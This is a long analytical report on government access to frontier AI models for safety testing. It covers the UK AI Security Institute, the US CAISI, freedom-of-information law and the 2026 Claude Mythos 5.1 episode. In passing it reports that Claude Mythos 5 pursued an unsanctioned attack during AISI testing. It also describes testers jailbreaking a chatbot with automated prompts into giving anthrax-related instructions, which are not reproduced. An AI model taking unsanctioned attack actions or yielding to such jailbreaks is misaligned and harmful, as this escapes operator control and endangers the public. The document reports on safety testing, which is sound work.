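Kanishka Narayan replied for the government in two sentences on 14 January. He wrote that the government "does not give a running commentary" on which models it is testing or has access to "due to commercial and security sensitivities", and that AISI aimed to publish results where those sensitivities allowed. He did not answer for any of the four companies, and he neither confirmed nor disputed the MP's assumption about Gemini 3.

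Narayan's refusal went further than Michelle Donelan's in 2024. She withheld only the names of models under test and cited only commercial reasons, while Narayan also declined to say which models AISI had access to. That protects any developer that withheld a model, because anyone could compare such a list with the models on sale and see what was missing.

The MP had asked about models that were already on the market. Whether AISI had access to each one before its launch was already settled, whereas the phrase "running commentary" suits a request for updates on unfinished work.

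Narayan repeated the sentence on 5 March, according to Parallel Parliament's *Grok* (2026), a copy of the exchange on a website that tracks parliamentary business. This time an MP had asked what information the department held on AISI's assessment of Grok, xAI's chatbot, which was also already public. Narayan did not say whether AISI had assessed it.

### What AISI publishes

AISI has never promised to publish everything it finds. In *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024), it said it aimed to release "a select portion" of its results and withhold proprietary, sensitive or national-security information. It also keeps the details of its tests confidential so that nobody can manipulate the outcome.

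The public often learns only how many models AISI has tested, such as the 16 in its first year. *Our First Year* (Ilott and Leung, November 2024), AISI's anniversary article, explained that AISI could not release all its results because these "often contain sensitive material". Narayan told MPs in October 2025 that the total had passed 30. These totals combine tests before and after release. AISI had tested at least three frontier models among the first 16 before launch, according to TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025). The totals also don't show how many models AISI asked for and did not get.

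Other publications give results without naming the models. When AISI released its first findings in May 2024, it identified the five models only by colour. Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024) reported that two of them could complete short software tasks and that all remained highly vulnerable to basic jailbreaks, prompts that get round a model's safeguards.

AISI took a similar approach in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 and based mainly on combined results from more than 30 systems. AISI said it wanted to illustrate broad trends, not to "compare specific models or developers". One of the main findings was that experts needed 40 times as much effort to jailbreak one model as another, although the two came out only six months apart. The summary names neither model, even though this would have helped a business choosing between chatbots.

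The AI Security Institute also publishes reports on named models. Its *Blog* lists pre-deployment tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in November 2024, and OpenAI's o1, a month later, both done with the American institute. In 2026 it added reports on the cyber capabilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K3. A report that September covered GPT-6 Astra's behaviour in simulated attacks. As of late October 2026, no title or summary on the blog named a model from Google, xAI or Meta, though the posts may discuss some.

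On 26 November 2025 AISI published findings on three Anthropic models, including what it called "a pre‑release snapshot of Opus 4.5". Claude Opus 4.5 was still Anthropic's newest flagship when the MP asked about the company's latest model. AISI had therefore publicly answered the Anthropic part of the question five weeks before the MP asked it, but Narayan still declined to confirm the answer. Perhaps the officials who drafted his reply did not check. More likely, they treat what AISI publishes at a time of its choosing as different from what a minister must disclose on demand.

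In its May 2024 progress report, the AI Safety Institute repeated the Chancellor's announcement in that year's Budget that the institute had tested a frontier model before deployment. It did not name the model and promised to share more "in due course". In January 2025 TIME reported, citing three unnamed people familiar with the matter, that the institute had tested Google's Gemini Ultra before its launch. Two of them said the test had found no significant risks that were not already known. If this was the test the Chancellor meant, the government had not published a result that reflected well on Google.

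### How far commercial sensitivity justifies the silence

The case for secrecy is sound before a launch. If the government said it could test an unannounced model, rivals would learn that the model existed and was probably close to release. They might also infer that it was powerful, because AISI concentrates on the models it considers riskiest. If the government said it could not, they would learn less, though they could take the answer as a sign that no launch was close.

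Almost none of this applies once the model is on sale. In 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic both mentioned AISI's early tests of o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in their launch documents, as TIME noted, so they evidently did not regard early access as a secret. Outsiders already compare developers on this point. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, compares eight of them in a table, *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025).

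After a model's release, its developer could lose money if the government said it could not test the model. A bank or hospital might prefer a model that government experts had examined before launch, and a developer that had not provided one might lose the contract. The developer has a commercial interest in avoiding that loss, but it would lose the business because customers had learned something true about its product. Protecting that interest is a weak reason for a government to stay silent when it relies on developers to keep a voluntary promise.

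Saying only that AISI cannot test a model could still be unfair to the developer, because AISI may never have asked for access, and customers might then blame the developer for AISI's choice. The government could prevent this by also saying whether AISI had asked.

Some details of the access remain sensitive after launch. In September 2025, the AI Security Institute (AISI) acknowledged in *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* that Anthropic and OpenAI had given it non-public tools and details of their safeguards. Describing those tools could help a competitor or someone trying to defeat the safeguards. But AISI thanked both companies by name for deep access without describing what it had received, so it can confirm that it has access without revealing sensitive details.

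The government may also have promised confidentiality. According to *Our 2025 year in review*, a summary by AISI's director (Beaumont, 2025), the government's memorandums of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and the Canadian developer Cohere all include commitments to work with the institute. The terms on which AISI receives particular models are not public. They might forbid it from saying that it has a model, or only from disclosing what it learns from one. Narayan cited sensitivities and did not mention any contractual duty.

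### How far security justifies it

Security is a strong reason to keep some test results private. AISI tests whether models can help with weapons and cyber-attacks, and detailed results could show a criminal which model is most useful. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times article republished by The Star, describes a reporter's visit in May 2026. Four AISI experts were trying to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. It refused at first, so they used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts, until it gave them a list of materials and step-by-step instructions. The newspaper agreed to withhold the chatbot's name "for safety reasons".

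There was good reason not to name the chatbot, because that would have told readers which product had just failed and roughly how. But disclosing whether AISI had received it before launch would not have helped anyone make anthrax.

AISI does not apply this caution uniformly. The same article reports that AISI's testers had recently broken through the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours, and that the institute had found major gaps in every leading model it tested, including Claude and Gemini. In October 2026 AISI published an analysis of why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued an unsanctioned attack during AISI's own testing. The date AISI received a model seems unlikely to be more dangerous to publish than that analysis.

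If the government answered no for a model, attackers would learn that AISI had not examined its safeguards before launch and might target that model. This risk is limited for a public model, since attackers can try the safeguards themselves, and it shrinks further if AISI tests the model after release.

A complete list raises a more serious concern, because hostile states could use it to work out which models British officials had studied closely and where their knowledge was thin. AISI shares findings with Britain's security agencies, so the list would also reveal something about what those agencies know. This concern may justify delaying a list by some months, but it is a much weaker reason never to say, even after a model's launch, whether AISI had access to it beforehand.

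Officials could also defend a uniform refusal by arguing that if ministers confirmed access whenever they could and declined to comment otherwise, people would take each refusal as a no. Security agencies avoid this problem by neither confirming nor denying anything in a whole category. AISI would have to be consistently silent to do the same, but it has been naming models since November 2024. Each report that names a model already leads outsiders to wonder about the models that have no report.

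Narayan's two grounds therefore justify withholding test methods, weaknesses that developers have not fixed, the names of unreleased models and perhaps a current list of the models AISI can test, but they give little reason for secrecy about whether AISI received an already released model before its launch.

### What freedom-of-information law would allow

A minister can decline to answer an MP with little explanation, but officials need a legal reason to refuse a member of the public who requests the same information under the Freedom of Information Act 2000. The Act gives anyone the right to know whether a public authority holds particular information and to receive it, unless an exemption applies. A requester who is refused can complain to the Information Commissioner, the regulator, and then appeal to a tribunal.

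Most of the relevant exemptions are qualified. Even when one applies, the authority must release the information unless the public interest in withholding it is greater than the public interest in disclosure. This is the public-interest test, and several parts of the Act could come into play:

- Section 43 covers information that would, or would be likely to, harm someone's commercial interests. It is subject to the public-interest test.
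- Section 41 covers information that the authority obtained from someone else in confidence, if that person could sue over its release. There is no separate public-interest test, though a court would consider the public interest in deciding whether the claim could succeed.
- Section 24 covers information that the authority must withhold to safeguard national security, and the public-interest test applies.
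- Section 23 covers information that came from the security agencies or relates to them. It normally has no public-interest test. The National Archives cited it when refusing to release guidance on reviewing intelligence records.
- Section 36 covers information whose release would, in the reasonable opinion of a minister or other authorised person, harm the conduct of public affairs. For most central government information, the public-interest test applies.

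An authority can also refuse to confirm or deny that it holds the information, if confirming this would itself cause the harm an exemption is meant to prevent. This is the nearest legal equivalent to Narayan's answer.

If someone asked when AISI first received a named model that is now on sale, section 43 would be a weak reason to refuse. Most of the commercial harm from disclosure ends at launch, and the public has a strong interest in knowing whether developers keep their promises. Section 41 might protect what a developer told AISI about the model, but AISI's own record of when it asked for the model, or when its tests began, is less clearly information from the developer. The government might have a stronger case under section 36 if it argued that developers would cooperate less if their dealings with AISI were disclosed. Section 23 could apply to records that involve GCHQ, the signals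 intelligence agency, or its National Cyber Security Centre, which shares work with AISI.

The Commissioner has supported the Technology department on related exemptions. Someone asked for information about ministers' meetings with Amazon over an £8 billion investment, and the department released some of it but withheld the rest under sections 36, 40 (personal data) and 43. *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT)* (2025), a December decision by the Information Commissioner's Office, rejected the complaint about sections 36 and 43. Information about investment meetings is quite different from the date of a safety test, but the case suggests that a department can successfully withhold information about its dealings with a large technology company.

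National security arguments have also succeeded. The ICO's *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2025), a decision from November, concerned a request about the 2024 general election. The department released some of the information during the investigation, and the Commissioner accepted its use of section 24 for the information still in dispute. The tribunal judgment *Edward Williams v Information Commissioner & Anor* describes another case, in which the Home Office withheld even the titles of a unit's reports and the Commissioner decided that section 24 applied. If section 24 can cover report titles, it might also cover a list of model names.

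Someone has already asked the government for copies of its legal agreements, including "access agreements", with more than a dozen companies and organisations, among them Anthropic. The government refused under section 12 of the Act because finding the documents would cost more than the fixed limit, which for central government is £600, or about 24 hours of an official's time. It therefore did not have to decide whether an agreement with Anthropic was confidential or whether the public interest favoured releasing it.

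Narrower requests have had more success. In September 2024 someone asked how AISI had chosen the guests for its San Francisco conference and what the event would cost, and the department's *Response* (2024) gave part of the information a week later. UKTN's *No OpenAI trials have taken place since signing of UK MoU* (2026) reported that in March 2026 the department told the consultancy Valliance it had "not undertaken any trials" under the memorandum it had signed with OpenAI more than seven months earlier. These were apparently trials of OpenAI's products in government, not safety tests. But the department was willing to say that something had not happened with a named developer, which Narayan had declined to do for model access two months before.

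No ruling by the Commissioner on AISI's access to a particular model appears to be public. A request for one date, about one released model, would be hard to refuse on cost, so officials would have to defend a specific exemption to withhold it. The request would probably now go to the Cabinet Office, since AISI has become part of it.

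## The United States and its testing agreements without a public list of tests

The US government has announced which developers agreed to let it test their models, but it has not published a list of the models it received. By May 2026 the American institute had agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and had completed more than 40 evaluations. Readers can use the announcements to identify large developers with no announced agreement, but not to determine whether a company withheld a particular model after signing.

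### The memoranda of August 2024

On 29 August 2024 the institute, then called the US AI Safety Institute, announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes each one as a memorandum of understanding, a document setting out how two parties plan to work together. The memoranda created a framework for the institute to receive "major new models" from each company before and after public release.

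This was firmer than the Bletchley statement, which did not promise any particular institute access to models. But the announcement did not specify who decides whether a model is "major", how long before launch the institute should get it, or whether testers can have a version without safeguards. The memoranda may settle these points, but NIST described the documents without reproducing them, and the full texts do not appear to be public.

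Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, called the memoranda non-binding. Memoranda usually are, although a court would consider a document's wording as well as its title. If Jackson is right, a developer that withheld a model would break a promise but face no legal penalty.

The institute planned to work closely with Britain's AISI to give both companies feedback on possible safety improvements. (According to a Telegraph story relayed by The Straits Times in *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), the White House asked developers in 2026 not to give AISI models before release, but has since reversed that request.) The developers would learn what the testers found, but the institute made no similar promise to the public. Analysts at the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, wrote in *Controlling Advanced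 Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the agreements did not provide for public transparency on testing. They quoted NIST's press release when describing the terms, so they may not have seen the memoranda either.

### The agreements of May 2026

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST said the agreements built on earlier partnerships, which CAISI had renegotiated to reflect instructions from the Commerce Secretary and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. A spokesperson told Axios that the partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI were continuing and "reflect updated MOUs", or memoranda of understanding (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). Neither NIST nor the spokesperson said which terms had changed.

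NIST's announcement did not include the legal form of the three new agreements. They could be memoranda like the other two, but NIST again published a description instead of the text.

That description is more detailed than the one from 2024. The agreements allow the government to evaluate models before and after release, including in classified settings. Experts from other agencies may take part, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce. NIST also said that developers "frequently" supply models with reduced or removed safeguards, but it did not say which developers do this or whether any had declined.

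Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, said the company and the government would test Microsoft's frontier models, assess safeguards and help reduce risks to national security and public safety. In the remarks quoted in Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*, she did not commit Microsoft to supplying every model or to supplying models a set number of days before launch. Microsoft announced a similar agreement with AISI at the same time.

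CAISI's own position is not very secure. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* noted that it had no permanent legal standing and that bills to change this had not passed. Its director, Chris Fall, had just replaced Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher who was reportedly pushed out after four days over White House officials' concerns about his ties to the company. A director in that position would probably not accuse a developer in public without asking the White House first.

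### How federal law protects company information

The legal form affects what CAISI may keep secret. A memorandum of understanding does not come with its own secrecy statute, so the Freedom of Information Act applies. Under the Act, anyone can request a federal agency's records, and the agency must release them unless one of nine exemptions covers them.

Exemption 4 is the most relevant. It protects trade secrets, as well as privileged or confidential commercial or financial information that the agency obtained from someone outside the federal government. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that information is confidential at least when its owner keeps it private in practice and gave it to the government under an assurance of privacy. Under a 2016 amendment, an agency that withholds such information must also reasonably foresee that disclosure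 would harm an interest the exemption protects. Unlike British officials applying section 43, US officials do not have to weigh that harm against the public interest.

An unreleased model and the design of its safeguards would easily qualify for the exemption covering commercial secrets. CAISI's own record of its requests and test dates is harder to fit under that exemption because, like AISI's, it did not come from the company. The company's reply did, but a refusal seems unlikely to reveal a commercial secret once the model is on sale. CAISI could still try other exemptions, such as those for classified information and internal deliberations.

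Officials take some legal risk if they publish a developer's refusal before anyone requests the information. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose companies' confidential business information unless the law authorises them to. It covers information about a company's "operations", a broad term. The Act probably doesn't cover the bare fact that a developer withheld a released model, but a cautious lawyer might still advise against disclosing it. When someone requests information that a company has marked as confidential, the agency must normally consult the company before releasing it, and the company can sue to prevent the release.

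Stricter rules would apply if any of the May 2026 agreements were a cooperative research and development agreement, a type of contract that federal laboratories use for joint research with companies. The statute on these agreements forbids a laboratory to disclose confidential commercial information that it gets from its partner. It also lets the laboratory withhold results of the joint work for up to five years if they would have been confidential had they come from the company, so CAISI could keep its own test findings secret. But NIST's announcement does not indicate that CAISI used this type of contract, and the rules cover research information, not a company's decision to stay out of the research.

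### What the institute has published

The institute published joint reports with AISI on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 within four months of the 2024 memoranda. Whatever confidentiality terms the companies had agreed to evidently allowed the institute to publish results, perhaps with the companies' consent.

CAISI left OpenAI and Anthropic to publish the details of some later work with them. NIST reported that CAISI and AISI had helped find security problems in the two companies' systems, then referred readers to the companies' blog posts for the improvements that followed. This credits developers that cooperate and lets them decide how much to disclose. A developer that had withheld a model would have little reason to write a post about it.

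Axios noted that CAISI has also published an evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Anyone can download DeepSeek's main models, so CAISI could test them without an agreement or early access. The evaluation shows that CAISI is willing to publish findings about a named company, but not whether it would criticise an American developer whose cooperation it needs for the next test.

In May 2026 NIST said CAISI had completed "more than 40 such evaluations", some of them on unreleased advanced models. The tests of unreleased models are good evidence that developers give CAISI real early access. But the total is the least informative figure in the record, despite being the largest. Like AISI's totals, it combines tests before and after launch and leaves out failed requests. NIST also did not break the total down by developer, and several evaluations could concern the same model.

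CAISI could publicly list each model it tests once the model is on sale, even if it publishes no results. Without such a list, its silence about a new model is as ambiguous as AISI's.

### Meta and the search for a named refusal

The closest American case to a public refusal became known through the New York Times, which reported on 23 June 2026 that the Trump administration was pressing Meta to submit its models for voluntary review. According to Reuters, the Times cited four people familiar with the confidential request, which officials had made by email. It described Meta as the only major American developer without an agreement to share its models with the government.

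Meta confirmed part of this. Its spokesperson, Francis Brennan, said the company was "working through the details" and hoped "to sign the agreement soon", so it evidently had not yet signed. But Stanciuc (2026), in *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI*, pointed out that Meta had not confirmed what the emails said and that the account rested on the Times's reporting, not on any official disclosure.

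The Commerce Department did not accuse Meta of anything. Ben Kass, a spokesperson, said that CAISI regularly talked to companies about voluntary agreements and that the story was "not unusual", according to The San Juan Daily Star. In his published remarks, he defended CAISI's work but did not say whether Meta had withheld a model.

These statements suggest that the terms were unsettled more than that Meta had refused. Meta had released its Muse Spark model in April, before the Times's report, but neither Reuters nor Stanciuc reports that CAISI had asked for access to it before launch. If CAISI first approached Meta after the launch, Meta did not refuse early access to Muse Spark. Meta had joined the Bletchley and Seoul pledges, but neither clearly required it to sign a separate agreement with CAISI.

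Readers can easily miss a gap in a list of companies that agreed. In May, Tom's Hardware concluded from the new agreements that every major American frontier developer now took part in government testing. Seven weeks later, the Times reported that Meta did not. NIST had neither claimed that the list was complete nor mentioned who was absent. Amazon, another Seoul signatory that develops its own models, is also missing from both of NIST's announcements. It may have an unannounced agreement, or CAISI may not have sought one.

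xAI's record has a different gap. The company joined the Bletchley and Seoul pledges, but NIST did not announce an agreement with it until May 2026, twenty months after those with OpenAI and Anthropic. xAI released Grok 4 during that time. The same gap exists for Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and it is weak evidence about any of them, because CAISI may have tested their models informally or chosen not to ask.

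The American institute is not known to have said publicly that a developer withheld a particular model, though it may have done so in a document that attracted no attention. Developers may also have refused requests that nobody disclosed.

### Early access under the 2026 executive order

President Trump changed the arrangements for early access on 2 June 2026 with Executive Order 14409. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told several departments and agencies to design a voluntary framework within 60 days. It works in three steps:

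1. The government sets a threshold, using a classified test of how well AI models can carry out advanced cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the signals intelligence agency, decides which models cross it and become "covered frontier models".
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.
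3. The developer and the government together choose the partners that will get the model early.

Thirty days is a maximum, so the framework also allows a much shorter period. The full window is about as long as the 20 business days in the European Union's code. The 30-day window ends when the trusted partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. The order rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory licence or approval for new models.

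The order doesn't require a public report on which models the government received or which developers declined to offer theirs. Officials are to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", and the government's access to a model comes with confidentiality and nondisclosure requirements. Those requirements would be a poor reason for refusing to name a developer that stays out, because it has given the government nothing to protect.

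CAISI has a smaller role in this system than in its own agreements. The order does not name it, and gives its parent department, Commerce, a consulting role through the director of NIST. The Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency lead the work. The NSA, an intelligence agency, decides which models count, using criteria that the public cannot see. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and judges models against it, with no outside check. It recommends independent assessment by research centres that the government already funds, and published criteria for choosing trusted partners.

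The White House finished the framework by the August deadline, but CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported that an official gave no details of its contents. On 4 August the White House would not say whether it planned to publish the document, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. If it did not, Semafor noted, companies outside the briefings might have to decide whether to join without knowing the terms. An unnamed official told Axios that the government would not necessarily publish something just because it was unclassified, according to tportal's *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja*, a Croatian news report. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported on 10 September that the framework was still unpublished.

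The secrecy makes it harder to say what counts as a refusal. If a developer released a powerful model without first offering it to the government, an outsider could not tell whether the NSA considered the model covered, and so whether the framework invited the developer to offer it. The Congressional Research Service warned that the voluntary design could leave gaps if major developers declined to take part or if officials defined covered models too narrowly. The public would have trouble finding either gap without seeing the criteria or a list of participants.

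Developers may also feel less free to decline than the word "voluntary" implies. The Congressional Research Service noted that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, and suggested that Congress consider how such measures affect companies' compliance with the order. The government has less need to name a developer publicly if it can privately apply this kind of pressure.

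In late September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed further promises at the White House, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes it as a continuation of self-regulation, focused on internal controls and independent audits. An auditor could check whether a developer had given CAISI the models it promised, but the public would learn the answer only if the auditor, the developer or the government published it.

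## Claude Mythos 5.1 and the White House request in September 2026

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to a limited group of American organisations. The Financial Times reported about a week later that AISI had not received the model, and AISI's director acknowledged this in a letter to MPs the same month. On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to give AISI new models until US officials had tested them. By 11 October the White House had reportedly dropped the request.

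In the 2024 and 2025 cases, the developer seemed to be responsible for any delay or refusal. This time the US government may have been responsible, though almost everything known about its role comes from unnamed officials.

### Three models called Mythos

Anthropic used the name Mythos for three models in 2026, and AISI's access was different for the last of them:

- Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April. It was so good at computer security tasks that the company did not release it to the public, according to Vickers (2026), in *Mythos And AI Hacking*. Selected organisations could use it through Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing flaws in important software. AISI tested it, and Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, announced this himself. City AM's *AI security officials test Anthropic cyber threat* quotes him as saying that AISI's researchers had found it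 the "most capable model we've ever evaluated for cyber".
- Claude Mythos 5 followed in June, together with Fable 5, a related model that had extra safeguards and was open to the public. A minister told the House of Lords on 16 June that AISI had been among the few organisations to receive Mythos and Fable ahead of their release.
- Claude Mythos 5.1 came out on 1 September, alongside Fable 5.1. It has looser safeguards than an ordinary commercial model, and only approved Glasswing partners could use it. This is the one AISI did not get.

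Some reporters have confused the Mythos models. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* dates Mythos 5 to April, but that was when the Preview appeared. In October, Stan (2026), in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*, wrote that Anthropic had not shared "its Mythos model" with AISI, which is true only of Mythos 5.1. The difference matters because AISI had apparently examined both earlier models before their release, so not sharing Mythos 5.1 in September was a change from Anthropic's earlier cooperation.

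### The launch, the newspaper report and the government's reply

Anthropic's launch announcement gave the first clue that AISI, a British body, did not have Mythos 5.1. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes the announcement, which described the model as "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and said the company was coordinating with the US government to "expand access to a broader set of domestic and international partners". A careful reader could have drawn that conclusion, but Anthropic was describing who could use the model at launch, and the quoted passages do not mention AISI or testing.

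By 9 September the Financial Times had reported that AISI had not received the model. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, the newspaper said that comparable American organisations had received access and that British officials feared a wider protectionist shift among US developers. The Next Web had not verified the story independently. Ticong's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (2026) described the newspaper's sources as people familiar with the matter, who said the decision had caused concern in Whitehall and inside AISI. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) described a fear in Britain that Washington would become the only reviewer of advanced models.

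Several of these outlets wrote that Anthropic had "declined" to submit the model, which suggests that AISI had asked for it, but none of them quotes such a request. Anthropic did not publicly explain its decision and did not answer ITPro's questions.

The Cabinet Office, which had taken over AISI by then, replied for the government. LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’* quotes the statement in full. A spokesperson called AISI the world's best-funded security institute and said it "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic, to make models safer". The spokesperson added that AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's strongest model, the previous week, before its public release.

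Asked about Mythos 5.1, the Cabinet Office spokesperson neither confirmed nor denied the newspaper report, but did confirm that AISI had early access to Astra, which had launched only days before. Someone who had missed the report would have concluded from this reply that AISI's relations with Anthropic were normal. Astra was a well-chosen example, because OpenAI had released it in the same week as Mythos 5.1 and it showed that AISI could still obtain a leading American model. But the government had refused to give this kind of information in January, when Narayan said in a written answer that it would not provide a "running commentary" on the models AISI was testing or could access.

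On 9 September, Sir Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, asked about the report at Prime Minister's Questions. Andy Burnham, who had become Prime Minister in July, agreed that AI "poses risks to our national security" and said it could also help keep the country safer. He pointed out that he had given Narayan a seat at the Cabinet table. In the remarks LBC quotes, he did not say whether AISI had received the model.

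### The committee's complaint and Henry de Zoete's letter

A committee of MPs was already having trouble arranging a meeting with AISI. The Commons Business and Trade Committee had asked in July to meet the institute as part of an inquiry into AI, business and the future of the workforce. On 7 September the committee's Labour chair, Liam Byrne, wrote to AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, to complain that the request had gone "unconfirmed until this week", almost two months after it was made (Byrne 2026, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*). AISI had then offered a date during the party conference recess, when the MPs would be away. "This is not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament," Byrne wrote, and he asked for a reply by 15 September.

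Byrne did not mention Mythos 5.1. The committee had made its request weeks before Anthropic released the model, so AISI cannot have started delaying to avoid questions about it. The complaint is better evidence that AISI was slow to make itself available to Parliament, one of the few places where someone could have asked its director about missing access.

De Zoete acknowledged the missing access in a letter to Byrne that September. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* quotes him as writing that Anthropic had "made clear" when it released Mythos 5.1 that "no organisations outside of the US had access to the model". He added that AISI was "in daily conversation with industry partners, including Anthropic", and had long-standing arrangements to test the major developers' models.

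De Zoete worded the sentence about access carefully. He attributed the information to Anthropic, although he was in a position to know firsthand whether his own institute had the model. He did not write that AISI lacked access, but left Byrne to infer it from AISI's location outside the United States. In the quoted passages, he also did not say whether AISI had asked for Mythos 5.1, what answer it got, or whether American officials had been involved. Describing everyone outside the US as excluded also made AISI's position look less like a decision about AISI in particular.

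De Zoete offered some reassurance in a second passage, quoted by Mint. He wrote that AISI's "trusted relationships" allowed it to test "a range of models that represent industry-wide capability jumps", and again gave GPT-6 Astra as the example. This may mean that AISI does not need every model, provided it sees at least one at each new level of capability. That is a reasonable way to research the risks of AI in general. It is less reassuring to anyone who wants to know whether a particular product is safe, because tests of Astra cannot reveal weaknesses in Anthropic's safeguards.

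De Zoete was writing after Anthropic's announcement and very probably after the Financial Times report, so he disclosed almost nothing that a newspaper reader did not already know. Still, his letter offered more than the government had in earlier cases. In 2025 AISI appears to have said nothing about when it received Gemini 2.5 Pro, even after Google had told TIME that the access came late. This time AISI's director made a written admission to a parliamentary committee about a named model from a named developer. The letter falls a little short of naming in the full sense, because he did not say that Anthropic had withheld the model from AISI.

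Narayan also wrote to Byrne, on 23 September. He discussed the government's approach to AI regulation and looked forward to a hearing in October (Narayan, 2026). He did not mention access to models, but he was answering a letter about regulation, so the omission proves little.

### The request from the White House

The next day Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House office responsible for cyber security policy. According to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, Politico cited two anonymous sources, a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official.

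The official told Politico that the United States wanted to make sure its own systems were secure before it shared the models with partners, and also gave a blunter reason, "because they're American companies". The first reason makes some sense for models that are unusually good at finding software flaws. Whoever gets such a model first can find the weak points in everyone's systems, and AISI shares its work with Britain's security agencies.

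A British official, also unnamed, confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg on 25 September, as Stan noted. Anthropic did not comment to Politico, OpenAI did not comment to Bloomberg, and the White House gave neither outlet an official response. Officials from two governments have therefore confirmed the request, but none on the record.

The senior official also claimed that reviewing models first had been US policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". This is hard to reconcile with AISI's record. AISI tested Mythos Preview in the spring, and the British government says AISI had access to Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra before their release. Both accounts could be true if American testers finished with those models early enough for AISI to get access before release. The official may instead have been presenting a new policy as an old one.

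The request may not explain why Anthropic kept Mythos 5.1 in the United States. Politico reported that Anthropic appeared to have complied so far and gave Mythos 5.1 as the example. Anthropic's launch announcement, which referred to coordinating wider access with the US government, also suggests that it complied. But the date of the request is not public, and if the White House made it after 1 September, Anthropic must have had some other reason for keeping the model in the country. In June the US government imposed export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic disabled the models for everyone just days after releasing them, according to iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models*. After that experience, Anthropic might have restricted Mythos 5.1 to the United States without being asked.

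The evidence about the models launched that month is even weaker. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, the same day OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. ITPro wrote under its headline that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month, but later in the article it added the condition that the reports be confirmed. Politico's story is evidence that the White House asked the companies to hold models back, but it does not establish that AISI had asked for access to Opus 5.5 or that it did not get access.

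The British response became vaguer after Politico's report. Early in September the Cabinet Office had promised that Britain would "continue to test the most advanced models". Later that month an AISI spokesperson told ITPro that AISI would keep working closely with the US and other partners "on the testing of advanced AI" and build its own understanding of these systems. This statement left out the earlier promise and the earlier reference to Astra. Its wording would have been accurate even if American officials had been doing all the testing, though press officers rewrite statements for many reasons.

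### The reported reversal and what AISI has tested since

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its position and that American developers could again give AISI early access without upsetting the White House. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters, whose account of the story ran in the Straits Times.

Narayan said in a speech in London the following day that the government had worked with Washington and the developers over the previous few weeks "to retain access" for AISI to the most powerful models before release. The talks had run from a gathering of AI developers hosted by the King at Dumfries House in Scotland to the United Nations General Assembly in New York. He confirmed that AISI was evaluating "the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon".

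"Retain" is an odd word to use, because AISI had lost access to at least one model. The Press Association described the same news as a reversal of a White House "ban" after lobbying by the minister, in a report LBC carried as *AI breach of UK cyber defences 'likely, if not inevitable', minister warns*. The Indian Express noted that ministers had never confirmed any wider loss of access. Narayan could therefore announce that he had solved a problem he had not publicly acknowledged.

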